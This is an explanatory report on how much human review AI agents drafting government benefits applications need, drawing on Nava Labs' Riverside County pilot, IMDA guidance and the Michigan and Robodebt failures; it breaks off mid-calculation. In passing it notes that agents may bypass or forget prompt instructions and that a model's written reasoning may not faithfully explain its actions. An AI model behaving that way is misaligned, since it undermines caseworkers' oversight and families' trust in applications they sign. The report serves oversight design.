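# Human review and success measurement for AI agents that draft government benefits applications

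## How an AI agent drafts a benefits application

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal, usually with a large language model picking each step. Some agents can now do the clerical work of applying for government benefits. They look up a client's details in an office's records and enter them into the application form on the benefits website, and a person checks the result. People who build and oversee these tools disagree about how much that person should check, and when. Much of the disagreement depends on how an application gets from a client's file to a government decision.

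The agent described here is the Form-Filling Assistant from Nava Labs, a division of the public benefit corporation Nava. According to Nava Labs (2026), caseworkers in Riverside County, California, used it in a pilot to fill in applications with real families. The tool handles forms for several programs. The example below uses the rules of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food, because its federal rules cover every stage in detail.

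### The caseworker and the eligibility worker

Two people outside the household usually handle an assisted SNAP application. A caseworker helps the client apply, and an eligibility worker employed by the state agency decides whether the client qualifies. Under the federal regulation *Program administration and personnel requirements* (eCFR), only state employees hired under a merit system may interview applicants and certify them for benefits, with a few exceptions such as disaster relief. Volunteers and other outsiders may help people fill in the form and gather proof.

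People don't always make this distinction. The SNAP regulations sometimes call agency staff "caseworkers", and so does Code for America, a nonprofit building tools with the AI company Anthropic for the government staff who administer SNAP. From here on, "caseworker" means only the helper, not the person who decides.

Sometimes applicants use the software directly, without a caseworker. AskCA's *California government AI assistant*, for example, lets residents describe a situation without giving personal information and returns next steps and links. It does not fill in forms. An applicant using a form-filling agent alone would supply the answers, review the draft and sign it. They would know their household better than any caseworker could, but would probably know the program's rules less well.

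### From the client's records to a signed form

The caseworker starts by giving the agent the client's name and the form's web address, according to Route Fifty's *How an AI agent can help caseworkers maintain the ‘human relationship’*. The agent then searches the county's case management system and other databases for matching data, which may be incomplete. In Riverside, the existing connection to the case management system covered basic demographic data but left gaps, according to Nava Labs' *How to scope and define human-centered agentic AI tools*. The caseworker therefore reviews what is missing before the agent starts filling in the form, and can ask the client for it.

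Next the agent opens the portal. Nava Labs' *Form-Filling Assistant* describes a loop in which the agent sends a command such as "click" or "fill" to a browser on a remote server, gets back a snapshot of the page, and uses the snapshot to choose the next command. The caseworker can watch the browser live, and the system records the session.

The agent can fill some fields, such as a phone number, by copying a value from the applicant's file. Other fields have no exact counterpart in the records, so the agent has to infer the answer. An early version of Nava Labs' tool answered "No" to the question "Homeless? Yes/No" after finding a mailing address on file. Caseworkers spotted the mistake, since a person with nowhere to live can still have somewhere to collect mail. The tool now labels values as either taken directly from source data or inferred by the agent, and caseworkers can edit both.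 These source labels help reviewers, but a value copied correctly from an out-of-date record is still wrong.

After filling in what it can, the agent lists the fields it could not complete. It can also flag oddities, such as a man over 70 on an application for pregnancy-related support, but Nava does not let it determine eligibility. The caseworker fills the gaps, corrects errors and solves any CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep automated programs out. Nava also chose not to let the agent submit the finished application, although the technology would have allowed it.

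*Certification of Eligible Households*, the main body of SNAP application rules in the eCFR, requires an adult household member or an authorized representative to sign the form, which must include a statement certifying under penalty of perjury that its contents are true. States may accept electronic signatures, and the regulation's examples include clicking a "Submit" button. In a portal that works this way, the final click both sends the form and signs that certification. A rule that "a person must submit" is then too loose, because the person who clicks must be entitled to sign.

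The same regulation lets a household file an incomplete form if it has a name, an address and a signature. The agency's deadline and the household's benefits both run from the filing date. If an agent's drafting process holds an application back until every field is full, an eligible family could lose several days of food money, when it could have filed on the first day and supplied the rest later.

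### After submission

The agency must then verify the household's income and identity, usually its residency, and other facts where they apply. It must give the household at least 10 days to provide proof. If unverified information from another source contradicts what the household stated, the household gets a chance to resolve the discrepancy before the agency decides.

An eligibility worker must also interview a household member at initial certification, according to *Regulatory Basis for Interviews* from USDA, the federal department in charge of SNAP. The interview can be by telephone, and it must happen early enough for an eligible household to get benefits within 30 days of filing, or within seven days in urgent cases. The interviewer must explore unclear and incomplete answers with the household, not just read through the application. According to a USDA toolkit, eligibility workers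 also use the interview to resolve questionable or inconsistent information. The agency approves or denies the application only after the interview.

The interviewer provides a second human check after the caseworker's. This check seems more likely to catch blank fields and contradictions, which prompt questions, than plausible wrong answers. Without labels showing where each answer came from, an interviewer who sees "No" beside "Homeless?" cannot tell whether the client gave that answer or the agent guessed it.

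### How an agent differs from a script

Government offices automated form-filling well before language models, using robotic process automation (RPA), which replays recorded mouse movements and keystrokes or follows other fixed rules. *UFO2* (2025), a paper on desktop agents, notes that reordering buttons or relabelling a menu can silently break an RPA script. If a state portal swaps the boxes for home address and mailing address, a script that types by position will put each address in the wrong box until someone notices. An agent that reads the labels on the page has a good chance of filling in both boxes correctly.

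*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026), an experiment in healthcare software, makes a similar contrast based on earlier research. RPA often has to be reconfigured because page layouts change, while agents adapt better but may need more computing power and cost more to run.

Nava Labs acknowledges that its agent is also less predictable than traditional automation, and it recommends robotic process automation (RPA) for fully repetitive processes. This drawback affects review more directly, because a few correct runs are weaker evidence that the next one will be correct. A script that handles a form correctly will handle an identical form correctly again, but an agent may not.

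### A household of 40 fields, and two ways to harm it

An invented household is the example throughout. A mother and her 20-year-old son sleep in their car and collect mail at a friend's address. Their SNAP form has 40 fields. The agent copies 30 of them, including names, dates of birth and the mailing address, from records. It infers 7, including whether the household is homeless and who belongs to it. The mother answers the remaining 3.

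In this illustration, the agent gets two of the inferred fields wrong. It answers "No" to the homelessness question, as Nava's early version did, and it leaves out the son because the mother's file lists only her. SNAP rules count a person under 22 who lives with a parent as part of the parent's household, even if they buy and cook their own food. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, warns that an agent's mistake at one step can spread through later ones. Here, leaving out the son also leaves out his wages, so the income fields match the wrong household size.

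The two mistakes can cause opposite kinds of harm. The false "No" could leave an eligible household with too small a benefit, or with none for a while. Under the regulation, agencies do not have to verify residency when they cannot reasonably do so, for example when a household is homeless. A family recorded as housed may instead be asked for proof of address that it cannot provide. In states that offer a deduction for homeless households' shelter costs, the family may also miss that deduction and receive a smaller benefit.

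eCFR's *Restoration of lost benefits* requires an agency to pay back benefits that a household lost through the agency's error, generally for no more than 12 months. A mistake on a form the household signed may not count as the agency's error, so the household might have no claim to the benefits it lost.

Leaving out the son's wages could instead cause an overpayment. Under the SNAP regulations in eCFR, the household must repay an overpayment whether it resulted from an intentional violation, an honest mistake by the household or an error by the agency. If the AI agent made an error and the mother signed without noticing, that would presumably count as an honest household mistake. Every adult who was in the household at the time of the overpayment is liable. So is an authorized representative who caused it, which could include a caseworker who signs on a client's behalf.

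For honest mistakes, the agency normally collects by cutting the monthly benefit by 10% or $10, whichever is more. A household on $300 a month would lose $30 of it and take two and a half years to repay $900. The agency can claim overpayments going back as far as six years, while households can usually recover wrongly withheld benefits for only the past 12 months.

### Where a person can stop the agent

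A checkpoint is a planned point where the agent stops until a person answers a question, confirms a value or reviews the work. A takeover is an unplanned intervention in which the person takes control, perhaps because the agent has opened the wrong page.

Software documentation uses "checkpoint" differently from this report. In LangChain's *Checkpointers*, the manual for a popular toolkit for building agents, a checkpoint is a snapshot of the program's data at a given step, which this report calls a saved state. The manual's example program has two trivial steps and produces four snapshots, none of which a person looks at. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise dozens of checkpoints in a workflow that never waits for a person.

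A workflow that pauses for a person needs saved state to resume. In LangChain's toolkit, an interrupted step restarts from its beginning, so a step that had already typed something into a form could type it again unless the developer guards against this. Nava Labs closes an idle remote browser after 10 minutes but keeps the chat history, so a caseworker who leaves to track down a client's pay stub may have to reopen the portal on returning, even though the conversation is still there.

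IMDA's framework sets out four levels of human involvement, which differ in how often the agent stops. It is written for organisations of every kind, so the benefits examples in the table are illustrations based on the 40-field household.

| Level | When the agent waits for a person | The 40-field household |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Before every action | The caseworker approves all 40 entries and each click between pages |
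| Agent and human collaborate | At significant steps; the person can also step in at any time | The agent stops for the mother's 3 answers, again at the 7 inferred fields, and before submission |
| Agent operates, human approves | Only at critical steps or failures | The agent fills in everything it can without stopping, then waits at a CAPTCHA and before submission |
| Agent operates, human observes | Never, though audits may follow | Once the mother has signed, the agent sends the form with no caseworker's approval; a supervisor checks a sample of forms the next week |

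IMDA treats the level of involvement separately from what the agent has permission to do. An agent with no means of submitting a form cannot submit one, however rarely it stops. This is a stronger safeguard than a written instruction not to submit. In its advice on one open-source agent, IMDA prefers controls in the system itself because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt.

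SNAP's signature rule also means that no application can be entirely at the fourth level, because a household member or representative still has to vouch for the contents, whether or not a caseworker has read them.

Real tools do not always fit into one row. The page that accompanies the Form-Filling Assistant's code describes the caseworker approving every step, which is the first level. Nava Labs' own guide describes the second level, where the agent asks for confirmation "at key points" and a person can pause it or take over. The illustrative household's application would need 40 approvals at the first level and a handful at the second.

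## The case for a person approving every step

The strictest view is that the caseworker should approve each of the 40 entries in the illustrative household's form separately. The mother signs the form under penalty of perjury, and a wrong answer can cost her family food money, so someone she can question should review every answer before she signs. Supporters also point to Michigan and Australia, where governments let software accuse benefit recipients with few human checks and later had to refund many of them.

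The best-known arguments for human control are about government decisions or AI in general, so they apply only loosely to a caseworker clicking "approve" beside a phone number. *SNAP Merit Staff Preserve Program Integrity*, from the anti-hunger group Food Research & Action Center (FRAC), defends the rule that trained, nonpartisan public employees must decide SNAP cases. Bill Shorten, the Australian minister who dealt with the aftermath of the country's robodebt failure, created thousands of permanent public service jobs and called this "putting the 'human' back into human services", according to InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023). Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, also wants humans in the loop, according to Will's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (2026). He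 compared deploying AI to handing a child a gun, where the adult remains responsible for what happens.

### The law on decisions

A statute, the U.S. Code's *Administration*, allows only merit-system employees to certify SNAP households. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service, which oversees SNAP, says certification includes interviewing applicants, deciding eligibility and benefit amounts, and making case changes that could affect benefits. Its examples do not include typing answers into an application.

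The staffing rule partly reflects bad experience. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service links "systemic failures" to states' use of private contractors and other staff from outside the merit system. The agency also reports that in 2009 Kevin Concannon, then a USDA under secretary, warned states that outsourcing parts of the application process had made enrollment more complex. The rule may be loosening, however. In a May 2026 memo, *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP): Merit Personnel and Waivers*, the agency invited states to propose trials in which people outside the merit system certify households. These trials would change which people make the decision but would not hand it to software.

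SNAP agencies do already let software complete some routine actions alone. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program -- Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) includes several examples, all using fixed-rule software:

- In Illinois, a bot processes a household's periodic report automatically if nothing has changed. Otherwise it creates a task for a worker.
- In Texas, a bot compares case files with death records. If the data match perfectly, it triggers a notice of adverse action to a one-person household whose member is reported dead.
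- In Georgia, a bot prepares some renewal applications and flags mismatches with existing records. A worker then reviews the case and makes the decision.

Georgia's bot is the closest of these to a form-filling agent, and a person checks the case after the software has prepared it. State agencies that want to use AI need federal approval first. They must explain how the AI will affect the duties of merit staff, and how they would audit its individual actions if someone appealed. The memo applies to state agencies, so it probably doesn't cover a charity that uses an agent to help clients apply.

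Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, has a similar staffing rule. A state's Medicaid agency may delegate eligibility decisions only to a government agency with merit-based personnel standards. This rule also applies only to the decision, not to drafting the application.

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output and stop them. The high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits. These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, and they will now start on December 2, 2027 for this group of systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 14 will require that people be able to intervene, not that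 they approve every action. A tool that only helps applicants write their answers may not count as high-risk.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. An agent's draft is not such a decision when an eligibility worker still has to approve or deny the application.

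### The law on drafts

The rules that do apply to the draft concern the applicant's signature. The U.S. Code requires the signer to vouch for the answers and certify that every household member is a citizen or an eligible non-citizen. The form must also warn applicants that they may be prosecuted for knowingly giving incorrect information, according to the eCFR. A mother who overlooks the agent's mistaken "No" beside "Homeless?" has not knowingly lied, but she has vouched for an answer she never gave, and her household may have to repay any benefits it receives in error.

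The accountability argument is strongest here, because nobody can honestly certify 40 answers without having seen them. If an authorized representative applies for a household, the U.S. Code requires that person to be an adult "sufficiently aware of relevant household circumstances".

The statute's rules for telephone signatures are a possible model for doing this with an agent. The state must record both the applicant's spoken agreement and the information they agreed to, then promptly send the household a written copy with a simple way to correct mistakes. An office using a form-filling agent could do something similar by reading the finished answers to the mother before she signs, though this provision does not require it.

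None of these rules requires a caseworker to approve anything. They are a stronger argument for having the mother check all 40 answers once, before signing, than for having a caseworker approve each answer as the agent types it.

The caseworker's approval gives the family someone to go back to. If their benefits are too low, the mother can ask a person who saw the form why it says "No" and get help correcting it. She cannot do that with a vendor's software. However, a vendor or a manager could also use the logged approval to blame the caseworker for an error, even if the caseworker had ten seconds to review the answer and no way of knowing it was wrong.

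### Michigan's fraud accusations

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer program to identify fraud and assess penalties. The system falsely accused more than 20,000 claimants, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000, according to Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reported that an early partial review found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, or 93%.

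*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the results of the state's full review, which was larger and separated cases the computer had settled alone from cases it had passed to an investigator. The review covered only accusations that nobody had appealed.

| Who made the original fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
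|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

These rates imply about 34,000 reversals in the first group and 10,000 in the second. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud, so a reversal did not always mean that the claimant owed nothing.

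The gap between 85% and 44% is the best statistical evidence for having a person approve every step. It is weaker than it looks because the agency did not choose at random which cases to pass to investigators, and those cases may have been stronger from the start. Also, 44% is a very high error rate for fraud accusations that had already gone to an investigator.

Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives an interim count. By May 2017, the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases that had "some level of staff involvement" and reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5%. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had originally averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter.

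In a hypothetical case, a worker earns $1,300 a week for six weeks, loses the job, and claims unemployment benefits for the remaining seven weeks of the quarter. The employer reports $7,800 for the quarter, which averages $600 a week over 13 weeks. The worker therefore appears to have hidden wages while claiming benefits, despite earning nothing in those seven weeks. An investigator who uses the same averaging rule as the computer will reach the same wrong answer.

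The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. If the averaging cases had been sound, the reversal rate in the interim count would have been about 13%. Most of the errors that got past staff therefore came from a bad rule.

The other reversals are more encouraging for supporters of human review. In 15% of them, the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information. Missing information was a problem in the automated cases too. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that records obtained by the Detroit Free Press pointed to a fault in importing data, so the system often accused people on incomplete information. Reviewers could have filled some of those gaps by phoning claimants, but not by approving what was already on the screen.

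Michigan responded by putting people back into the decision in August 2015, when it stopped making fraud findings by computer alone. Claimants who had sued in federal court then secured an agreement that formalized the change, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

### Robodebt

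Australia's Robodebt scheme made almost the same mistake with a different pay period. It compared the income welfare recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. When the figures differed and the recipient did not explain why, the system spread the employer's total evenly across fortnights and charged the recipient for any apparent overpayment. Benefits legally depended on what people actually earned each fortnight, so the average could not prove a debt.

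Before Robodebt, compliance officers investigated about 20,000 of these mismatches a year. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked employers for detailed pay records. Robodebt moved most of this work online and left recipients to disprove the debt. Reducing human involvement was critical to the savings the government expected, according to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

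By late January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through it. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts totalling A$1.751 billion. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reported that the commission named the removal of human checks as a major cause of the harm.

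The commission's report also contains evidence that human involvement alone was not enough. A manual version of the scheme in 2015 had staff but still relied on tax office data to raise a debt when someone did not respond. Department lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) says that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, raised concerns that year about the lack of testing. Tribunal members later set aside individual debts because averaging could not prove them, but the department corrected only those cases and continued the scheme.

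Raymond Sun, of the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, said the key message of the Robodebt royal commission's report was basically that there should have been a human in the loop, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reported that the commission wanted "human agency" at the centre of automated systems. In its two recommendations on automation, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked for a clear way to challenge decisions, plain explanations, rules that outside experts can inspect, and a body to audit the systems, but it didn't ask for a person to approve each decision.

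### What a person would have added

In both cases the rule was wrong, and removing people from the process let it do far more damage. The older Australian reviews clearly involved some real checking. An officer who asked an employer for pay records could discover that someone had earned nothing in a particular fortnight, even if their average income suggested otherwise. Michigan's reviews are harder to judge, since "some level of staff involvement" could mean anything from a full investigation to a glance at the screen.

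The same distinction matters for the illustrative household. Suppose the agent enters "No" beside "Homeless?" because the records list a mailing address. A caseworker who sees the address and approves the answer repeats the agent's reasoning, but asking the mother where she slept last night would correct the mistake. A rule that someone must approve every step doesn't ensure that the caseworker asks her.

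Human reviewers also limit harm by being slow, even when they miss errors. Robodebt covered around 1,000 people in the last part of a limited release, then expanded to 20,000 letters a week, about as many cases as officers had previously reviewed in a year. At the officers' pace, a bad rule would have reached far fewer people before the complaints started. A caseworker who handles one family at a time similarly limits how many families are affected by an agent that keeps misreading mailing addresses. But one review per application would provide the same limit, so this advantage does not justify 40 approvals.

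Both scandals also involved governments taking money back from people. A drafting agent helps a family apply for benefits, and an eligibility worker still interviews them before deciding. That makes an unchecked error in a draft less dangerous than an automated debt, though the worker can still miss a plausible wrong answer. Eligibility workers also make mistakes. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect, in a system that already requires human decisions.

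### What 40 approvals cost

Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at USDA, thinks agencies can no longer keep a human in the loop. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said at an October 2026 conference, according to Will. He would let agents work without a person only if the agents had minimal privileges and the agency had strong risk management and network protections. He was talking about government technology generally, but a benefits office with too few caseworkers faces the same problem.

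In the illustrative household, 40 approvals at 10 seconds each would take nearly seven minutes. A caseworker with 10 such applications a day would spend over an hour on approvals. Most of that hour would go to checking names, dates and phone numbers, because 30 of the 40 values are copied from existing records. By the time the homelessness question appears, the caseworker may have clicked "approve" 20 times without finding anything wrong. Later evidence on reviewers helps show how well people keep checking in those conditions.

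Supporters can reply that skipping the check often moves the work elsewhere. Robodebt's online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries, and the promised savings did not materialize. According to Bridge Michigan, claimants' inadvertent errors caused 78% of Michigan's improper unemployment benefit denials in 2020. A knowledgeable person reading the form before submission might have prevented some of them. Careful review also doesn't have to delay a family's SNAP benefits, since the household can file an incomplete form first and finish the answers later.

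This is a good argument for keeping the caseworker, but a weaker one for having them approve every entry. A caseworker who spent seven minutes asking the mother who lives with her, who earns money and where they sleep would probably find both errors in the illustrative form, but might find neither if they spent that time approving 40 boxes.

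## The case for a few planned checkpoints

People who favor planned checkpoints would let the agent fill in names, dates and other copied fields without stopping. It would wait for a person only where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, or where the records lack something the form requires.

IMDA recommends roughly this for all kinds of organisations because it considers continuous oversight of all agent work impractical at scale. Nava Labs reached a similar view by testing its form-filling agent with caseworkers in Riverside County.

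According to Nava Labs' *How to adapt agentic AI for caseworkers*, many popular agents suit software developers and other experts, who use them for their own benefit and have time to review the output. A caseworker uses an agent on behalf of a client, in a live and often short meeting. The caseworker is responsible for what the agent does, and the result affects the client.

Nava concluded against adding more approvals, partly because constant prompts encourage "rubber stamping", where a tired caseworker accepts whatever the agent suggests. Caseworkers also told Nava that they wouldn't want a tool that added redundant typing and review. That complaint matters even if the worry about tiredness is exaggerated, since caseworkers who dislike the tool can go back to filling in forms by hand.

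### The Riverside County pilot

The pilot ran at the Riverside County Children and Families Commission, also known as First 5 Riverside County, which spends tobacco tax revenue on services for children up to age five. Frontline staff spent about half their time navigating benefit applications, the project team said at a December 2025 webinar covered by Route Fifty. In Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery*, Anahi Avila, a social worker at the commission, described handling dozens of cases a week. Some client meetings last for hours, and others spread over several days while people look for documents.

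Nava built the tool with Amplifi, a Los Angeles nonprofit formerly known as Imagine LA. Nava Labs (2025) announced in June that Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, had funded the tool with $1.5 million.

The commission itself paid nothing at first. In July 2025 its staff sought authority to join an exploratory project that required no investment, according to First 5 Riverside County's *Approve Contract with Imagine Los Angeles, Inc. for Benefit Navigator Pilot* (2025). That October, the commission and Nava signed First 5 Riverside County's *Data Sharing Agreement*, which also carried no charge. The agreement limited Nava's total liability to $7,000 or the amount the commission had paid under it, whichever was less. The commission therefore apparently could not have recovered any money from Nava for an ordinary mistake by the agent. This gave it a strong reason to catch errors itself,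 though later contracts may have different terms.

Nava showed a prototype in December 2025. Twenty staff in public-facing roles then tested the tool in a four-month pilot from February to June 2026, according to Nava Labs. Only about a dozen were using it in March, so people probably joined in stages, as the data agreement had planned. On March 11 the commissioners voted 8–0 to pay Nava up to $175,000 to keep the tool running and evaluate it through October 31, according to First 5 Riverside County's *Commission Regular Meeting Minutes* (2026). The commissioners approved five other items in the same vote.

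The agent is not allowed to decide eligibility or submit an application. Nava Labs leaves the eligibility judgement to the caseworker. For SNAP, that judgement can only mean deciding whether an application is worth making.

The ban on agents submitting applications was apparently not part of the original plan. When Nava announced the grant, it described agents "completing and submitting applications, with caseworker supervision", and the data agreement still uses the term "AI submission agent" for the software. Stephen Rockwell, Imagine LA's chief innovation officer, called an agent that could gather existing data and submit an application "the holy grail" in an interview for *Elevating Empathy Over Bureaucracy With AI Agents* (Queram, 2025). Nava now says the final step belongs to the caseworker and the client, to preserve trust and accountability. Rockwell's comment suggests that not everyone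 on the project thought a person should always make the final click.

### Three planned stops

Before it types anything, the agent compares the form with the client's records and lists the questions that will probably need answers. The caseworker sees a message that some fields couldn't be filled automatically, with two choices, "Provide answers" and "Skip for now". Nava added this step while improving the tool. Foad Green, a Nava software engineer, said it lets the caseworker and client start looking for something like a medical record right away instead of discovering the gap halfway through.

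Skipping questions is useful because a SNAP household can file an incomplete form and have its benefits counted from that date. But it also lets a hurried caseworker put off an awkward question until the end of the meeting, when there may be no time left to ask it.

If the agent discovers while filling in the form that it needs a critical fact it hadn't anticipated, it pauses for confirmation. Nava gives income and Social Security numbers as examples of facts the agent should not guess. In Nava's example of a prompt, the agent asks whether a client named Rosa changed jobs in the last year and shows "Yes" and "No" buttons. Nava tries to use these prompts sparingly.

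When the agent finishes, an alert opens a summary of what it filled in, and the caseworker reviews the application before submitting it. This review is the only planned stop that covers every answer, including those the agent got wrong without any sign of trouble. In one of Nava's screenshots, a caseworker corrects the preferred language after the agent guessed Spanish.

The three stops also involve different kinds of work, which fits IMDA's advice. IMDA suggests a simple approve-or-reject choice for straightforward actions and direct editing for complicated ones. For high-risk actions, it says an organisation could require a written justification. It also recommends short requests that make the risk clear, since a reviewer may struggle to make sense of a long log.

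### Taking over between the stops

Planned stops don't help when a client suddenly asks a question or the agent opens the wrong page, so Nava Labs keeps two controls available throughout the session. "Stop" pauses the agent immediately so the caseworker can give it new instructions or edit the form. "Take control" hands the caseworker the agent's browser. When the caseworker hands it back, the agent continues with the changes in place. A colored dot shows whether the agent is working (green), the agent is stopped (gray) or the caseworker is editing manually (red).

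These controls have barely changed since the project began. Caseworkers told Nava they felt relieved and comfortable letting the agent work alone when they knew they could stop it. Nava also counts how often caseworkers use the buttons, as a sign of trust and accuracy.

But a stop button only helps if someone notices a reason to press it. Nava wants the caseworker to talk to the client while the agent types, so the caseworker will often not be watching and could easily miss a wrong answer that causes no error message.

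### Why Nava hid the agent's narration

Early prototypes displayed all of the agent's commentary in the chat because the designers thought transparency required it. Caseworkers found the commentary confusing because it used technical phrases such as "Executing the Fill action". They also said the processing details distracted them during conversations with clients, according to Route Fifty.

Nava moved the agent's actions, such as typing a name or clicking a date field, into a log that stays collapsed unless the caseworker opens it. Nava also rewrote the agent's instructions to make it describe the task in ordinary words, such as "Filling in the address field". The agent now avoids "I" because Nava thinks first-person messages imply awareness that the software lacks and make it less clear that the caseworker is responsible for the form.

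Hiding the narration probably reduces oversight less than it seems to. A running log shows what the agent did, but not whether it had good grounds. If the agent wrongly selects "No" beside "Homeless?", the log will accurately show that it selected "No". The log is more useful afterwards, for working out how an answer got onto the form.

Source labels are more useful during the review. The caseworker can hover over a label to see the agent's source and, for an inferred value, why the agent chose it. Nava says this helps caseworkers decide where to spend their time.

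IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. A caseworker can check that the file contains a mailing address, but not whether the address led the agent to its answer. But they don't need to know this to see that a mailing address is poor evidence of having a home.

### Does a caseworker approve every step?

The page that accompanies Nava's code has the caseworker approving every step, while Nava's advice to designers warns against exactly that.

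The advice to designers is the better description of the tool. It includes the actual prompts and explains when they appear. None of the prompts asks the caseworker to approve an individual click or entry. The page with the code describes the agent navigating portals and filling in forms "autonomously", which is hard to reconcile with approval at every step. According to the Nava Labs product page, caseworkers review the application after the agent completes it. The First 5 Riverside County data agreement promises staff control "at all critical decision points", which is much narrower than control over every action.

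"Approves every step" may mean only that a caseworker can see and change everything before submission. But an agency that relied on that wording could tell a family or an auditor that someone had individually approved a wrong answer, when that person had only seen it in a list of 40.

### The "Homeless?" error

An early version of Nava's agent treated a mailing address as proof that a client had a home. Nava Labs says such mistakes are hard to spot in demographic data because the output can seem logical at first. Nava Labs responded by talking regularly with caseworkers about unusual household situations. Nava doesn't say how many applications contained the error, or whether any reached an agency.

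The error is a serious problem for checkpoints that depend on missing information. The agent builds its opening list from the questions it cannot answer, so "Homeless?" drops off once the agent treats the mailing address as an answer. The later confirmation prompt doesn't appear either, because the agent sees no missing information. The wrong "No" then reaches the final review, where the caseworker has to notice it among the other answers.

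Having the agent stop when its confidence is low would help only if its confidence were lower when it is wrong. Suppose it stops whenever its confidence in an answer is below 80%. If it is 95% confident that an applicant with a mailing address has a home, it will never stop at that question, however often it is wrong. Raising the threshold to 96% would catch this error, but it would also stop the agent at every correct answer with the same confidence.

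One wrong inference can also hide other missing information. If the son in the illustrative household were on the form, his missing wages would be a critical fact that should make the agent pause. Because the agent has left him out, the income section looks complete.

### Where a checkpoint is worth the interruption

IMDA suggests requiring approval in four situations. The examples from benefits work are illustrations.

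| Situation | IMDA's examples | In a benefits application |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Editing sensitive data; actions that may create liability | Stating who is in the household or what they earn |
| Irreversible action | Sending a message; making a payment | Submitting the signed form |
| Unusual behavior | Opening a database outside the agent's job | Entering an income ten times last year's |
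| A user's own rule | Asking before purchases above a set amount | An office that serves many homeless clients always asks about housing |

A wrong answer in a draft is easy to change until the form goes to the agency, so on most forms irreversibility alone would justify only one checkpoint, just before submission. Earlier checkpoints make sense when later answers depend on the one being checked, or when the only person who knows the answer is about to leave.

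In one of IMDA's cases, Bank of Singapore uses agents to read tax filings and other documents and draft a memo on where a customer's wealth came from. People first review the work after the agents have assessed the income and financial documents, so they can catch an error in the income figures before it affects the whole memo. Designated reviewers must also approve the final result.

IMDA's list leaves out whether the reviewer can tell that something is wrong, although IMDA's wider advice asks for reviewers with the right expertise. When Dayos, an automation company that IMDA also describes, gave an agent its internal IT requests, it scored each type of request on whether a person could realistically review each step, how serious a mistake would be, and whether the action could be undone. The agent resolves 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it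 proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The case study reports how much money Dayos saved but no error rates, so it is better evidence of how to sort tasks than of how safe the result was.

These ideas lead to a simple rule for benefits forms. An extra checkpoint is worthwhile when:

*chance of an error × lasting harm × extra chance of correcting it > cost of the interruption*

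"Lasting harm" means whatever the family would still lose after later corrections, so it accounts for both how serious the mistake is and how much of it can be reversed. The "extra chance" is how much more likely the caseworker is to catch the mistake by stopping earlier than by waiting for the final review. If the caseworker would catch it at the final review anyway, stopping earlier adds little.

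An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the last part matters. Suppose the agent gets the homelessness question wrong 10% of the time, and each uncorrected error permanently costs a family $200. Asking the mother where she slept raises the chance of correcting an error by 80 percentage points because she knows the answer, so the question is worth $16 on average. Showing the caseworker only the mailing address and asking for approval might raise it by 5 points, which is worth $1, because the caseworker doesn't know where she slept.

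The same arithmetic shows that saving caseworkers' time is a weak reason to have few checkpoints. At $40 an hour, a 15-second check costs about 17 cents, which could be worth spending even on a copied date of birth. If the date had a 0.5% chance of being wrong and an error cost the family $50, a check that raised the chance of correcting the error by 80 percentage points would be worth 20 cents.

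The better argument is that extra prompts make people worse at checking the important ones. Suppose each of the household's 7 inferred fields has a 10% chance of being wrong, and each of its 30 copied fields has a 0.5% chance. The average form then has 0.7 errors in the inferred fields and 0.15 in the copied ones. A caseworker who checks only the inferred fields, with a detection rate of 90%, corrects 0.63 errors per form. (The detection rate is the share of the agent's errors that a reviewer finds and corrects.)

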